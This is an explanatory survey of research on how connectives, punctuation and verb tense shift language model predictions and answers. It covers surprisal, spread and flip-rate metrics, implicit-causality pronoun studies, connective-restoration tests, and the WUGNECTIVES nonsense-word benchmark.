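# How connectives, punctuation and verb tense change the answers of large language models in reasoning tasks

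## Surface markers and how a model's preferences are measured

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a text, it computes how likely each possible next piece is, and a chatbot writes its replies by picking one piece after another according to those probabilities. Surface markers are small visible elements of a text that signal how its parts relate: connectives such as "because" and "although", punctuation marks, and the verb forms that express tense and aspect. Replacing a single marker can change which continuation (the text that follows a given beginning) the model ranks highest, and with it the answer to a reasoning question. The answer often should change, since "because" and "although" have different meanings. But answers also change after edits that preserve the meaning, and they sometimes stay the same after edits that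 reverse it.

### Tokens, probabilities and surprisal

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, strings of characters that often occur together. Many common words are a single token, while others are split into several. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) gives the example of "probability", which a tokeniser might split into "_prob" and "ability", where the underscore stands for the space before the word. Punctuation marks become tokens too, so they are part of the model's input just as words are. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far.

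The probability of a longer continuation is the product of its token probabilities, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ | beginning) = p(t₁ | beginning) × p(t₂ | beginning, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | beginning, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Products of probabilities quickly become tiny, so researchers usually work with logarithms. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, so less expected words have higher surprisal. Because logarithms turn products into sums, a word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals (*How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, 2025).

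In an invented example, a model is given "The road was icy, so Ana drove" and assigns "_slow" a probability of 0.5 and then "ly" a probability of 0.5. The word "slowly" therefore has a probability of 0.25 and, with logarithms to base 2, a surprisal of 1 + 1 = 2 bits. If replacing "so" with "but" lowers the probability of "_slow" to 0.0625 and leaves that of "ly" at 0.5, the word's probability falls to 0.03125 and its surprisal rises to 4 + 1 = 5 bits. The 3-bit increase means that "slowly" is now one eighth as probable. Papers that use natural logarithms report surprisal in nats, and 3 bits are about 2.1 nats.

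The example leaves out the probability that the word ends after "_slow". The next token could be "ly", so the probability of "slow" as a whole word has to include the chance that the next token starts a new word. GPT models and many others attach the space to the token that follows it, which makes this probability easy to forget. Pimentel and Meister showed that many linguistic studies had omitted it. When they corrected two earlier analyses, the measured values changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions held.

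### Connectives, punctuation, tense and aspect

A connective is a word or phrase that states how two clauses or sentences are related. In *Isolating the extra-logical features of but and so*, Larralde, Moyer and colleagues take the sentence "Camille has a lab meeting and he is running late" and change only the connective. With "but", readers infer that people expect Camille at the meeting and that he is not there yet. With "so", they infer that the meeting has made him late for something else. Human readers spend measurable time on this extra content. In two reading experiments, people took longer over "but" and "so" than over "and", even though the sentences were only about which letters occur in a three-letter word.

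Punctuation marks show where one unit of text stops and another starts. Moving the full stop in "Dana passed because she studied all night. The neighbours played music" gives "Dana passed because she studied. All night the neighbours played music", which changes who was busy all night. Other punctuation does not affect meaning in this way. Test prompts for language models often open with a few solved examples, separated by a character called a delimiter. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only that character. Using a semicolon instead of a line break there does not change the wording of the questions or their given answers.

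Tense places an event in time, while aspect presents it as complete or in progress. "Ben built a shed" entails that he finished it, but "Ben was building a shed" does not, because he may have given up halfway.

Linguists call the link between two stretches of text a discourse relation. The Penn Discourse Treebank is a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles in which annotators labelled these relations by hand. Webber, Prasad and colleagues sort them into four classes in *The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual*. The examples in this table are invented.

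| Class | Main relations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | overlap in time; one event before another | She ate before she left. |
| Contingency | cause (as reason or as result), condition, purpose | The match stopped because it rained. |
| Comparison | concession, contrast, similarity | The match went on although it rained. |
| Expansion | example, addition, alternative, more or less detail | Many birds migrate. Swallows, for example, fly south. |

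Concession matters more than any other relation in the experiments on connectives. It holds when one part of the text raises the expectation of a consequence and the other part denies it, as in "It rained, but the match went on." Even trained annotators found it hard to separate from contrast, which only highlights differences. Webber and colleagues therefore decided to label any pair that fits both definitions as concession. In the earlier version of the corpus, about 75% of the explicitly marked cases in these two categories were labelled contrast. Under the new rule, 78% are labelled concession. A model's score on concession therefore depends partly on how the makers of the test separated it from contrast.

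Some connectives can mark more than one relation. "Since", for example, can give a reason or a time. A relation can also hold without a connective. Of the 53,631 annotated items in the corpus, roughly 24,200 have an explicit connective, while in about 21,700 the reader must infer the relation from two neighbouring stretches of text. When an experimenter replaces "because" with a full stop, the causal link may remain, but it is no longer explicit.

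### Edits that should move the answer and edits that should not

*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests with nonsense words, discusses a speaker who prefers one unnamed place to another and hates snowy winters. The speaker might say, "I prefer X to Y because I hate snowy winters." A reader who knows nothing about X can conclude that it does not have snowy winters. Replacing "because" with "although" reverses the conclusion, so that X has snowy winters and the speaker prefers it anyway. This is a meaning-changing edit because it alters what the text says, and the correct answer to "Does X have snowy winters?" changes from no to yes. Replacing a line break with a semicolon between the solved examples in a prompt is a meaning-preserving edit, so the correct answer stays the same.

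A model can therefore change its answer too little, as when it answers "no" to both sentences about X, or too much, as when its answer changes with the delimiter. *CheckList*, the testing method of *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), has a separate test for each failure. An invariance test applies an edit that should leave the prediction unchanged, and a directional expectation test applies one that should shift it in a known way. Both compare the model's predictions with each other, so they work even on texts that have no labelled answers. Neither test is much use alone, because a program that always answers "no" passes every invariance test, and a program that changes its answer at the slightest edit does well on yes-or-no questions whose answer should reverse.

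Deciding which kind an edit belongs to is harder than the snowy winters example suggests. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) counts a rewording as meaning-preserving if it keeps the truth-conditional meaning, so that the new text is true in exactly the same circumstances as the old one. This test works well for synonyms and for changes from active to passive voice, but connectives are harder to classify. Larralde and colleagues point out that the three sentences about Camille are equivalent on a strictly truth-conditional view, since each is true whenever he has a meeting and is running late. Some linguists reject that view and count the causal link as part of what a sentence with "so" asserts. When testing a model, the practical solution is to check whether the edit changes the correct answer to the question being asked. The answer to "Is Camille running late?" is the same under all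 three connectives, but the answer to "Is the meeting the reason?" is not.

The text must also allow only the expected answer, because otherwise a "wrong" answer may just be a different reasonable reading. Winters can be more or less snowy, so the speaker could add that X gets some snow too, just less than Y. Brubaker and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with tall buildings, and for their test they chose properties that a thing more plainly has or lacks, such as being an island.

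The cleanest way to measure these effects is with a minimal pair, two texts that differ in only one controlled element. The two sentences about X are a minimal pair, as are the two beginnings about the icy road. Looser edits are hard to interpret. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) compared meaning-changing edits and meaning-preserving rewrites with superficial control edits, measuring how far each shifted the numerical patterns inside a model. The meaning-preserving rewrites produced large shifts, sometimes larger than those from the meaning-changing edits. Because the edits mixed changes of content with changes of wording, the comparison could not isolate the effect of meaning.

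### Spread and flip rate

Once there are several versions of a test that ought to give the same result, the simplest summary is the distance between the best and the worst. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, call this the spread:

spread = highest accuracy over all versions − lowest accuracy over all versions

Su and colleagues computed the spread over 30 delimiters. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 78.6% of the questions correctly with "@" between the solved examples and 33.0% with "?", a spread of about 46 percentage points. A spread depends on how many versions the researchers try, because adding a version can widen the gap but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues sampled ten prompt formats per task for their main comparison and treat the spreads they found as lower bounds.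 A spread over 30 delimiters is therefore not directly comparable to a spread over ten formats.

Spread compares whole test scores, so it can miss many changes in individual answers. The table shows ten invented multiple-choice questions, answered before and after an edit that keeps their meaning.

| Item | Correct option | Answer before | Answer after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | none |
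| 2 | D | D | D | none |
| 3 | A | A | C | right to wrong |
| 4 | C | C | C | none |
| 5 | B | D | B | wrong to right |
| 6 | A | A | A | none |
| 7 | D | D | B | right to wrong |
| 8 | C | A | C | wrong to right |
| 9 | B | C | A | wrong to wrong |
| 10 | A | B | B | none |

Accuracy is 60% both before and after the edit, so the spread over the two versions is zero. The flip rate, which is the share of items that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, is 40% (four of the ten items). Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* to compare language models with compressed copies of themselves, but it also works for comparing an original prompt with an edited one. The flip rate excludes item 9 because its answer changed from one wrong answer to another. In the compression study, counting such cases would have raised the multiple-choice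 flip rates by 20 to 40%.

If *a* is the share of items that change from right to wrong and *b* is the share that change from wrong to right, accuracy changes by *b* − *a* and the flip rate is *a* + *b*. The flip rate is never smaller than the size of the change in accuracy, and the two are equal only when all the flips go in the same direction.

Real results resemble the invented table. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, none newer than 2025, several paraphrases of each question. They compared each model's answer to the original wording with its most frequent answer across all wordings. For the small open model Qwen-3 1.7B, the two disagreed on 23% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set that invites popular misconceptions, even though accuracy was exactly the same by both counts. For OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1, the disagreement was 14%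 on the factual questions of SimpleQA, with accuracy almost unchanged, but only 3% on school mathematics. On the factual tests, the figures also count changes from a wrong answer to no answer, so they are not pure flip rates. They also do not measure the effect of surface markers, because Faghih and colleagues discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original, including those that differed only in punctuation.

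Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance between gains and losses to the margin, the difference in probability between a model's first and second choice. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.76 on questions the model got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong. Wrong answers therefore change more easily, which offsets the fact that only one of the three other options in a four-option question is correct. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports the same pattern when the order of the answer options changes, with flips concentrated on items whose two leading options are nearly tied. It also warns that a low flip rate is not necessarily a good sign, since an item that keeps the same wrong answer never flips.

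### Two ways of reading an answer

All these counts depend on deciding what the model's answer was, and there are two common ways to do so. In one, the experimenter feeds each permitted answer to the model, reads its probability without letting the model write anything, and takes the most probable option as the answer. This method can detect changes in probability that are too small to change the answer. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses it to find the largest drop in the log-probability of the correct answer across several versions of a problem. An ideal solver would show no drop. The study's threshold for counting a model as sensitive is a drop of 0.5 nats, such as a fall in probability from 0.80 to about 0.49.

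The other way is to let the model write and then extract the answer from its text, for instance by checking whether the output begins with the expected word. Sclar and colleagues scored their tasks by both methods and found even larger spreads when they matched the written output. *Hey, wait a minute* (2025) considers a forced choice between two prepared replies but instead uses replies that the models generate. Brubaker and colleagues needed both methods in one study. For most of their 17 models, they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", adding up those of spelling variants such as "yes". One was a reasoning model, which is trained to write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. They let this model write its trace and took the answer from a marked box at the end.

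## How connectives and full stops steer the next clause

Most people continue "John scared Mary because" by talking about John. *Implicit causality in GPT-2* (Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg, 2022) gives the example ending "he put on a Halloween costume". They continue "John feared Mary because" by talking about Mary. Psychologists use the term implicit causality for the way a verb describing an event between two people leads readers to expect that a particular one of them caused it. The expectation changes with the connective, so an experimenter can replace "because" with "and so" or a full stop and check whether a language model still predicts that the same person will be mentioned next.

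### The human pattern

The clearest human data come from German. The linguists Torgrim Solstad and Oliver Bott gave 52 people sentence beginnings with verbs such as "fascinate" and "admire", followed by "weil" (because) or "sodass" (and so), and collected 2,080 continuations. After "Mary fascinated Peter because", people tended to write about Mary, and after "Mary fascinated Peter and so", they tended to write about Peter. With "admired", both preferences were reversed. Across the verbs, the preference for the subject after "because" correlated at −0.94 with the preference for the subject after "and so", an almost perfect reversal. *Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs* (Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues, 2025) uses these continuations as the standard for judging models.

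Both verbs describe a feeling that one person causes and the other has. An explanation is usually about the person who causes the feeling, while a consequence is about what the person who has it does next.

A full stop leaves the relation open. After one of these verbs and a full stop, about 60% of human continuations are explanations, compared with 20 to 25% after other verbs. The chance that the next clause is about the subject is therefore a weighted average over the possible relations:

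P(subject next) = sum over relations of P(relation) × P(subject next | relation)

"Because" raises the probability of an explanation to nearly 1, leaving almost none for other relations between the clauses. Upadhye, Bergen and Kehler (2020), in *Predicting Reference*, cite an English experiment with verbs such as "aggravated", in which 85% of continuations were about the subject after "because" and 60% after a full stop. If 60 of every 100 continuations after a full stop were explanations, and 85% of those were about the subject, explanations would account for 51 of the 60 continuations about the subject. The other 40 continuations would include 9 about the subject, or about 22%. On this account, the connective settles which relation holds, and any preference for one person over the other comes from the verb given that relation.

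Readers use this information quickly. In an eye-tracking study that Larralde and colleagues describe, how long people spent reading "because he" depended on whether the verb pointed to the man or the woman. They also read "and he" faster than "because he" or "but he".

### Early tests on models

Upadhye and colleagues ran the first tests on two models now of historical interest, GPT-2 large, from 2019, and Transformer-XL, from the same period. They wrote 24 sentence frames with one man and one woman, and filled them with 20 verbs like "aggravated", which point to the subject, and 20 like "praised", which point to the object. They also used 18 phrases about handing something over, such as "handed a gift to", in two forms, "handed" and "was handing". Each sentence ended in a full stop, "because" or "and as a result". They measured the probability of the subject's pronoun as a share of the combined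 probability of "he" and "she", so 50% means no preference. The human figures come from earlier experiments with different sentences.

| Verb | What follows | Humans | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aggravated | full stop | 60% | 51% | 59% |
| aggravated | because | 85% | 61% | 63% |
| aggravated | and as a result | – | 43% | 31% |
| praised | full stop | – | 51% | 66% |
| praised | because | – | 45% | 42% |
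| praised | and as a result | – | 50% | 47% |
| handed | full stop | 57% | 52% | 54% |
| handed | and as a result | – | 47% | 26% |
| was handing | full stop | 80% | 57% | 62% |
| was handing | and as a result | – | 63% | 45% |

After a full stop, the choice between verbs like "aggravated" and verbs like "praised" made no difference to Transformer-XL's results and shifted GPT-2's slightly in the wrong direction. After "because", GPT-2's figures for the two groups of verbs differed by 21 points, in the right direction. GPT-2 had evidently learned something about these verbs, but the effect appeared only when the connective stated how the clauses were related. A person who reads "John praised Mary." expects a reason even without "because".

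"And as a result" caused the largest shift for "aggravated", cutting GPT-2's preference for the subject from 59% to 31%. People also shift towards the person affected. No reversal was expected for "praised", because in the human studies that Upadhye and colleagues cite, results of praising are also mostly about the object.

The effect of aspect was weaker. "Was handing" draws attention to the giver while the event is still going on, and it raised the human preference for the subject from 57% to 80%. GPT-2's rose by only 8 points after a full stop, but by 19 after "and as a result". Upadhye and colleagues could not explain why the effect should depend on the connective. (What "was handing" entails about the gift's arrival is a separate question of logic.)

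Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models*, kept "because" constant and varied the verb on a larger scale. They combined 246 verbs with 14 pairs of nouns such as "king" and "queen", in both orders, to make 6,888 sentence beginnings. They then measured the surprisal of "he" and "she" right after "because". In 25 small networks of an older design, the verb shifted surprisal by only 0.02 bits, which they dismissed as spurious. In Transformer-XL, the verb affected surprisal only when the pronoun referred to the subject. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, had lower surprisal for the expected pronoun with both kinds of verb and both genders.

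The same expectation also affects how people continue a sentence without "because". They are more likely to describe the children after "John detests the children of the musician who" than after "John babysits the children of the musician who", since people expect a reason for detesting someone, and the reason is probably something about the children. GPT-2 XL's predictions did not change in this way. Like the full-stop results, this suggests that the model's use of the verb's bias depended on an explicit connective.

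### When the stated cause contradicts the verb

A model could pass the pronoun test by associating "praised … because" with the object, without taking in the reason that follows. Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard (2021), in *John praised Mary because he?*, checked for this in two steps. They first gave each of 305 verbs a bias score:

bias = 100 × (subject wins − object wins) / (subject wins + object wins)

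Scores range from −100, when every continuation was about the object, to 100, when every one was about the subject. The human scores came from 96 people. For the models, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues counted how often each pronoun was the more probable one across 200 versions with different names. Two of the six models, GPT and GPT-2 medium, predict text from left to right. The other four, from the BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA families, process the text on both sides of a gap, so they received complete sentences such as "John praised Mary because ___ was a dax", in which the invented noun gives no clue to whom the pronoun refers.

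The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.22 for both GPT models and between 0.58 and 0.72 for the others. GPT-2's correlation was low partly because of a preference for the object with almost every verb. Subtracting such general preferences raised its correlation to 0.38.

In the second step, the sentence stated a cause that identified the person. In "John criticised Mary because ___ was fed up", the missing pronoun has to be "he", although "criticised" leads readers to expect a cause about Mary. People take longer over such sentences but can still work out who is meant. Across 99 verbs, all six models did clearly better than chance, but the four that followed the human bias most closely made more mistakes when the stated cause conflicted with the verb's bias. The GPT models showed no consistent gap, but they had little bias to mislead them, so this was hardly a sign of better understanding.

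Huynh and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 gave sensible reasons as well as which pronoun it preferred. Given the 6,888 sentence beginnings from Davis and van Schijndel's study, the model generally preferred the pronoun that fit the verb, but it was at chance when the verb pointed to a female subject. The researchers then had the model finish 1,000 of the sentences and asked three people to rate how reasonable each ending was. Only 32% of the endings averaged 4 or more out of 5, even though the researchers had chosen common verbs, deleted repetitions and replaced offensive endings. In one low-rated sentence, a woman surprises a man because "he was wearing a black suit and a black tie", a reason that would make sense if it were about her. The other low-rated endings had the right pronoun but a poor reason, so a test of pronouns alone would have missed them.

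Results from other languages were no more stable. Zarrieß, Gröner and colleagues (2022) found weak biases in two German models, and these biases shifted unpredictably when the researchers changed the names or genders.

### Larger models and instruction tuning

ChatGPT behaved differently from GPT-2. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT's continuations referred to the object 95% of the time after verbs like "feared", and those of Vicuna, a smaller open model, also depended on the verb. Both models were larger than GPT-2 and had also gone through instruction tuning (further training on requests and good replies), so it was unclear whether size or tuning explained the difference.

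Kankowski and colleagues first tested ten German and multilingual models without instruction tuning, the largest with 7.5 billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers). They had each model write 6,080 full continuations, because the subject of a German clause need not come straight after the connective. Nine models distinguished the two verb types after "and so", but only one, a German model with 6.4 billion parameters, did so after "because".

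In a second study from 2025, *Instruction tuning modulates discourse biases in language models*, Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues compared four newer models before and after tuning, using the same German sentences. The table gives the correlation between the preferences after "because" and after "and so". In humans, this correlation is −0.94.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
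| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.09 | −0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.08 | −0.74 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −0.73 | −0.92 |

Tuning brought out the reversal in all but the smallest model. After "and so", the tuned version of Mistral continued about the subject of "admired"-type verbs 96% of the time, compared with 78% for people. Kankowski and colleagues conclude that tuning amplifies distinctions the model has already learned but cannot create them. However, the tuned models were also instructed to continue the sentence, while the others received only its beginning, so the models differed in prompt as well as training.

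They then removed the connective and ended the prompt with a comma, so that the model had to choose the relation itself. People gave an explanation 81% of the time. The untuned models did so only 15 to 17% of the time, and often continued the story with "as" or "while". The smallest tuned model gave explanations 12% of the time and the others 41 to 93%, but only Mistral favoured explanations with both types of verb. These percentages leave out 8 to 51% of each model's continuations, which the software could not classify, including those that began a new main clause. Even so, the gap between the untuned models and people is still large. Before tuning, Mistral already reversed its preferences when the connective was present, but it rarely gave an explanation when the connective was missing.

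All four models date from 2024, so the figures do not describe the frontier systems of 2026.

### Choosing "so" or "however"

Researchers can also test the link between connective and content in reverse, by hiding the connective and asking the model to restore it. *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (Pandia, Cong and Ettinger, 2021) started with 17,476 passages from the Penn Discourse Treebank. Eight models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families ranked 66 possible connectives and put the original first in 42 to 66% of cases.

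Accuracy depended heavily on the relation the connective marked. RoBERTa-large, the best model, restored 79% of the connectives that add something, such as "and", but only 34% of those that mark a result, such as "so". When BERT and RoBERTa models were wrong, they often chose "and", which fits almost anywhere. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) reports similar unevenness in a test where models had to tell original connectives from substitutes, such as "since" in place of "however" in a parliamentary speech. Scores were between 0.96 and 0.99 for one sense, but other senses were much harder.

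Natural passages contain many word-level clues. To remove them, Pandia and colleagues adapted 30 pairs of short stories from a psychology experiment. In one pair, Mr Brown needs new glasses and new shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. The missing connective is "so" or "therefore" if he then goes to the optician, and "however" or something similar if he goes to the shoe shop. The two versions use almost the same words, so the model has to infer whether his action fits his priorities.

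BERT-base chose correctly in 73% of the "however" stories and 27% of the "so" stories, but did not get both versions right in any pair. The two percentages add up to 100, as they would if the model chose the same kind of connective for both stories in every pair. Five of the other seven models got both versions right in 0 to 7% of pairs, and RoBERTa-large did so in 10%. The best model, ALBERT-XXL, scored 30%, or nine pairs, while random guessing would give about 25%. With only 30 pairs, this difference is not evidence that it performed above chance. The other models scored too far below 25% to have been choosing at random. They usually chose the same kind of connective regardless of the story's outcome.

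### Expectations after "even so"

A model that cannot choose the right connective might still adjust its predictions when given one. Cong, Chersoni and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effect of Discourse Connectives on Transformer Surprisal*, tested this with stories in which, for example, Liz either aces or fails a history exam and then goes home and celebrates. Without a connective, "celebrated" fits the good result, but with "Even so" before the last sentence it fits the bad one, because "even so" signals something the reader would not otherwise expect. Cong and colleagues measured the verb's surprisal in GPT-2, its smaller version DistilGPT-2, and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

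The table shows GPT-Neo's average surprisal relative to the version without a connective in which Liz aces the exam. The values follow from the differences Cong and colleagues report, on their logarithmic scale.

| Before the verb | After acing | After failing |
|---|---|---|
| no connective | 0 | 2.1 |
| "Even so" | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| "However" | 2.1 | 1.2 |

"Even so" made celebrating less surprising after a failure and more surprising after a success, enough to make success the more surprising case. The reversed gap was about a quarter the size of the original (0.54 against 2.14). In the two smaller models, the gap between the "even so" versions was not statistically significant.

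Cong and colleagues conclude that the effect of the connective disappears with "however", and relate this to the distinction between concession and contrast: "however" can mark a difference without denying an expectation. Their figures can also be read another way. The difference that disappeared was between two odd stories. In one, Liz fails the exam and celebrates, with no connective; in the other, she aces it and, "however", celebrates. If "however" does deny expectations, the two should be about equally surprising. Comparing success with failure after the same connective is more direct. With "however", celebrating was significantly more surprising after success than after failure in all three models, the reverse of the order without a connective. The gap in GPT-Neo was 0.86, larger than with "even so".

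They also replaced the full stop before the connective with a comma, giving "failed it, even so, she went home". In GPT-Neo, the pattern stayed mostly the same across eight connectives, with "still" the main exception. The connective mattered most, and the punctuation before it had little effect. The reversal is less well established across languages. Britton, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *On the influence of discourse connectives*, found that Chinese models responded to both plausibility and connectives but struggled to reproduce the reversal.

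### What happens when the connective is removed

If a model uses the connective to choose an answer, deleting it should lower accuracy. Bhargava and Ng (2022) tested this in *DISCOSENSE* with 3,757 multiple-choice questions, each with a context, a connective and four possible endings, three of them machine-written. In one question, the context describes a friendly waitress who kept forgetting the customer's things, the connective is "For example", and the right ending is that she took forever to bring beer and fries. People chose correctly 95.4% of the time. Bhargava and Ng trained each model on similar questions, then tested it on the full questions, on the questions without the connective, and on the four endings alone.

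| Model | Full question | No connective | Endings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 34.99% | 34.94% | 32.70% |
| Longformer | 35.29% | 36.82% | 33.18% |
| ALBERT-XXL | 50.91% | 50.87% | 38.04% |
| ELECTRA-large | 65.87% | 56.75% | 43.33% |

Only one of the nine models, ELECTRA, lost much accuracy. ALBERT-XXL's accuracy changed by just 0.04 percentage points. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the runs varied enough that a true effect of up to about two points in either direction would fit this result, but a large average benefit from the connective would not.

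The null result means less for RoBERTa-large than for ALBERT-XXL. Bhargava and Ng had repeatedly replaced the wrong endings that RoBERTa-large rejected most easily, until its accuracy fell from at least 86% to 34%. Its low score therefore partly reflects how they built the test, and a model so close to the 25% guessing rate has little accuracy to lose. ALBERT-XXL lost almost 13 points when the context was removed along with the connective, so it was using the context to choose an ending, but it gained nothing measurable from the connective.

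This does not prove that ALBERT ignored the word. Gains on some questions may have cancelled losses on others, and only a flip rate would show this. Context can also make the relation clear without a connective, as it does between many neighbouring sentences in the Penn Discourse Treebank. Judging by the reported scores, Bhargava and Ng seem to have trained the models afresh on the shortened questions, so ALBERT may have learned to rely on other clues. All the models scored above 30% when given only the endings, so the endings contained some clues, perhaps in differences between human and machine writing. ELECTRA lost nine points without the connective, which shows that the connective did carry usable information.

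Replacing the connective would be a stricter test than deleting it. If "For example" becomes "However", the best ending is that the waitress remembered the garlic butter, so a model that gives the same answer to both questions must get one of them wrong. World knowledge can still help a model answer questions about waitresses and exams, which is why Brubaker and colleagues replaced connectives in text about invented places and things.

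## What models infer from a connective about unfamiliar things

Given the sentence "I prefer Dubai to New York because I hate snowy winters", a model can answer a question about Dubai's winters without using "because", since its training text covers Dubai. Brubaker and colleagues prevented this by replacing real names with invented ones, such as Wugsville. A model has no facts about Wugsville's climate to recall, so it has to infer the answer from what the speaker says, including the connective.

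Psychologists have long used nonsense words to study how people reason about things they know nothing about. Such words are never entirely meaningless to a language model, because a tokeniser breaks them into pieces that also occur in ordinary text. Brubaker and colleagues used a fixed set of five plural nouns (wugs, daxes, feps, geks and blickets), five places such as Fepopolis and five events such as Blicketbash. They rotated the words through the different roles so that a model would gain nothing from favouring a particular word, and they checked that such preferences did not explain the lowest scores. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning about rules with exceptions, instead uses nonsense words generated by a program that imitates spelling patterns letter by letter, with any real English words filtered out.

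### How the test works

The test, WUGNECTIVES, has 740 short utterances containing 41 connectives. Each utterance appears in 12 differently worded prompts, for a total of 8,880 items of three types. Each prompt contains a named speaker's utterance, then a question and an instruction to choose one of two answers, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Type | What the speaker says | Question | Answer |
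|---|---|---|---|
| Example | I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice. | Are daxes wugs? | Yes |
| Preference | Even though I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer feps to geks. | Are feps leafy vegetables? | Yes |
| Time | Blicketbash occurred before Gextravaganza. | Which event started first? | Blicketbash |

The preference items allow a direct comparison between causal and concessive connectives. They use ten connectives of each kind and ten properties, such as being an insect or an island.

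In "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", the word "although" signals that the preference is unexpected given the hatred. It is unexpected only if wugs are leafy vegetables, so the answer to "Are wugs leafy vegetables?" is yes. With "because", the hatred becomes the reason for the preference, which makes sense only if wugs are not leafy vegetables, so the answer is no. Brubaker and colleagues could not agree on what follows about the daxes, so they asked only about the preferred thing.

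Changing "hate" to "love" reverses the answer again. The last column of the next table shows the answer a model would give if it used only that verb and ignored the connective.

| Beginning, followed by "I prefer wugs to daxes" | Are wugs leafy vegetables? | Answer from "love" or "hate" alone |
|---|---|---|
| Because I love leafy vegetables | Yes | Yes |
| Because I hate leafy vegetables | No | No |
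| Although I love leafy vegetables | No | Yes |
| Although I hate leafy vegetables | Yes | No |

Sixteen of the 17 models form eight pairs, each with a version from before instruction tuning and one from after. The pairs cover five sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, two sizes of OLMo 2 and one of Llama 3.1. For these models, the answer was whichever option the model gave the higher probability, "Yes" or "No" in most items and one of two event names in the time items. The seventeenth model is the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 after further training on reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model. It wrote out its reasoning before answering, and if its answer was not in the required box, a script looked for "yes", "no" or an event name at the beginning or end of the text.

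### Results by relation

| Relation | All 17 models | The reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Example | mostly at chance, except Qwen 2.5 models from 7 billion parameters up | 82% |
| Cause | 13 models at least 5 points above chance for both reasons and results | above 75% for both |
| Concession | all at chance | at chance |
| Time | generally above chance, but uneven | strong in both orders |

The average was 53% for "for instance" and 63% for "for example". The two phrases mean the same thing, so the ten-point gap suggests that the models' answers depended partly on the phrase itself, not just on the relation it marks.

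No model did reliably better than guessing on concession. Scores were often below 50% when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence, as in the example about wugs. Random guessing would not produce that pattern, but answering from "love" or "hate" alone would, because it gets every concessive item wrong. It also gets every causal item right, so some of the models' correct answers on "because" items may not depend on the connective. A stricter score would give credit only when a model answered both the "because" and the "although" version correctly, so a model that answered from the verb alone would score zero.

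Concession also causes errors in text about ordinary things. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) discusses the sentence "Even though she had homework to do that night, Jesse helped Skylar study". People agreed that Jesse had homework, since the sentence says so. A model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another gave a high score to the view that the sentence contradicts this fact. It apparently treated the "even though" clause as denied. The study describes this error as recurring but gives no rate for it. The error is more basic than the ones about wugs, because recognizing that Jesse had homework requires no inference.

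Brubaker and colleagues looked for simpler explanations of the differences between connectives and between models. One possible explanation was that models do badly on rare connectives. They counted how often each of the 41 connectives appears in Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens of text, and compared the counts with each model's accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant. However, the counts combined all the meanings of a connective, so the count for "since" included uses that gave a reason and uses that gave a time.

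Instruction tuning made almost no difference either, with an estimated loss of 0.4 percentage points, well within the noise. In the German experiments on implicit causality, tuning had brought out the contrast between "because" and "and so" in three of four models, but those models only had to continue a sentence, not draw a conclusion from it.

The result for size is less clear. The estimated gain was 0.8 points per billion parameters, or about 11 points between the smallest and the largest Qwen model, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The data are therefore consistent with no effect of size or with a fairly large one.

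### Choosing the event mentioned first

High scores on the time items can be misleading, because a model can answer many of them by assuming that the event mentioned first happened first. With "then", "later", "afterwards" and most other connectives in the class that Brubaker and colleagues call precedence, the earlier event has to be mentioned first, as in "Wugfest happened. Then Daxday took place." In this class, only "before" and "even before" can move to the front and reverse the order, as in "Before Daxday took place, Wugfest happened."

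Most connectives in the other class, succession, can go in either position. "Daxday happened once Wugfest took place" and "Once Wugfest took place, Daxday happened" both mean that Wugfest came first, but only the second sentence mentions it first.

| Rule | Precedence | Succession |
|---|---|---|
| always choose the event mentioned first | 92.5% | 56.4% |
| always choose the event mentioned last | 7.5% | 43.6% |

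A model that scored 90% on precedence would thus do slightly worse than a rule that ignores the connective. Averaging the two classes would hide this problem, since the first rule would then score about 74%, which looks like moderate understanding. The succession score is better evidence because neither rule does well on that class. The rules may explain why many models scored so differently on the two classes, but Brubaker and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot show whether a model follows one of them.

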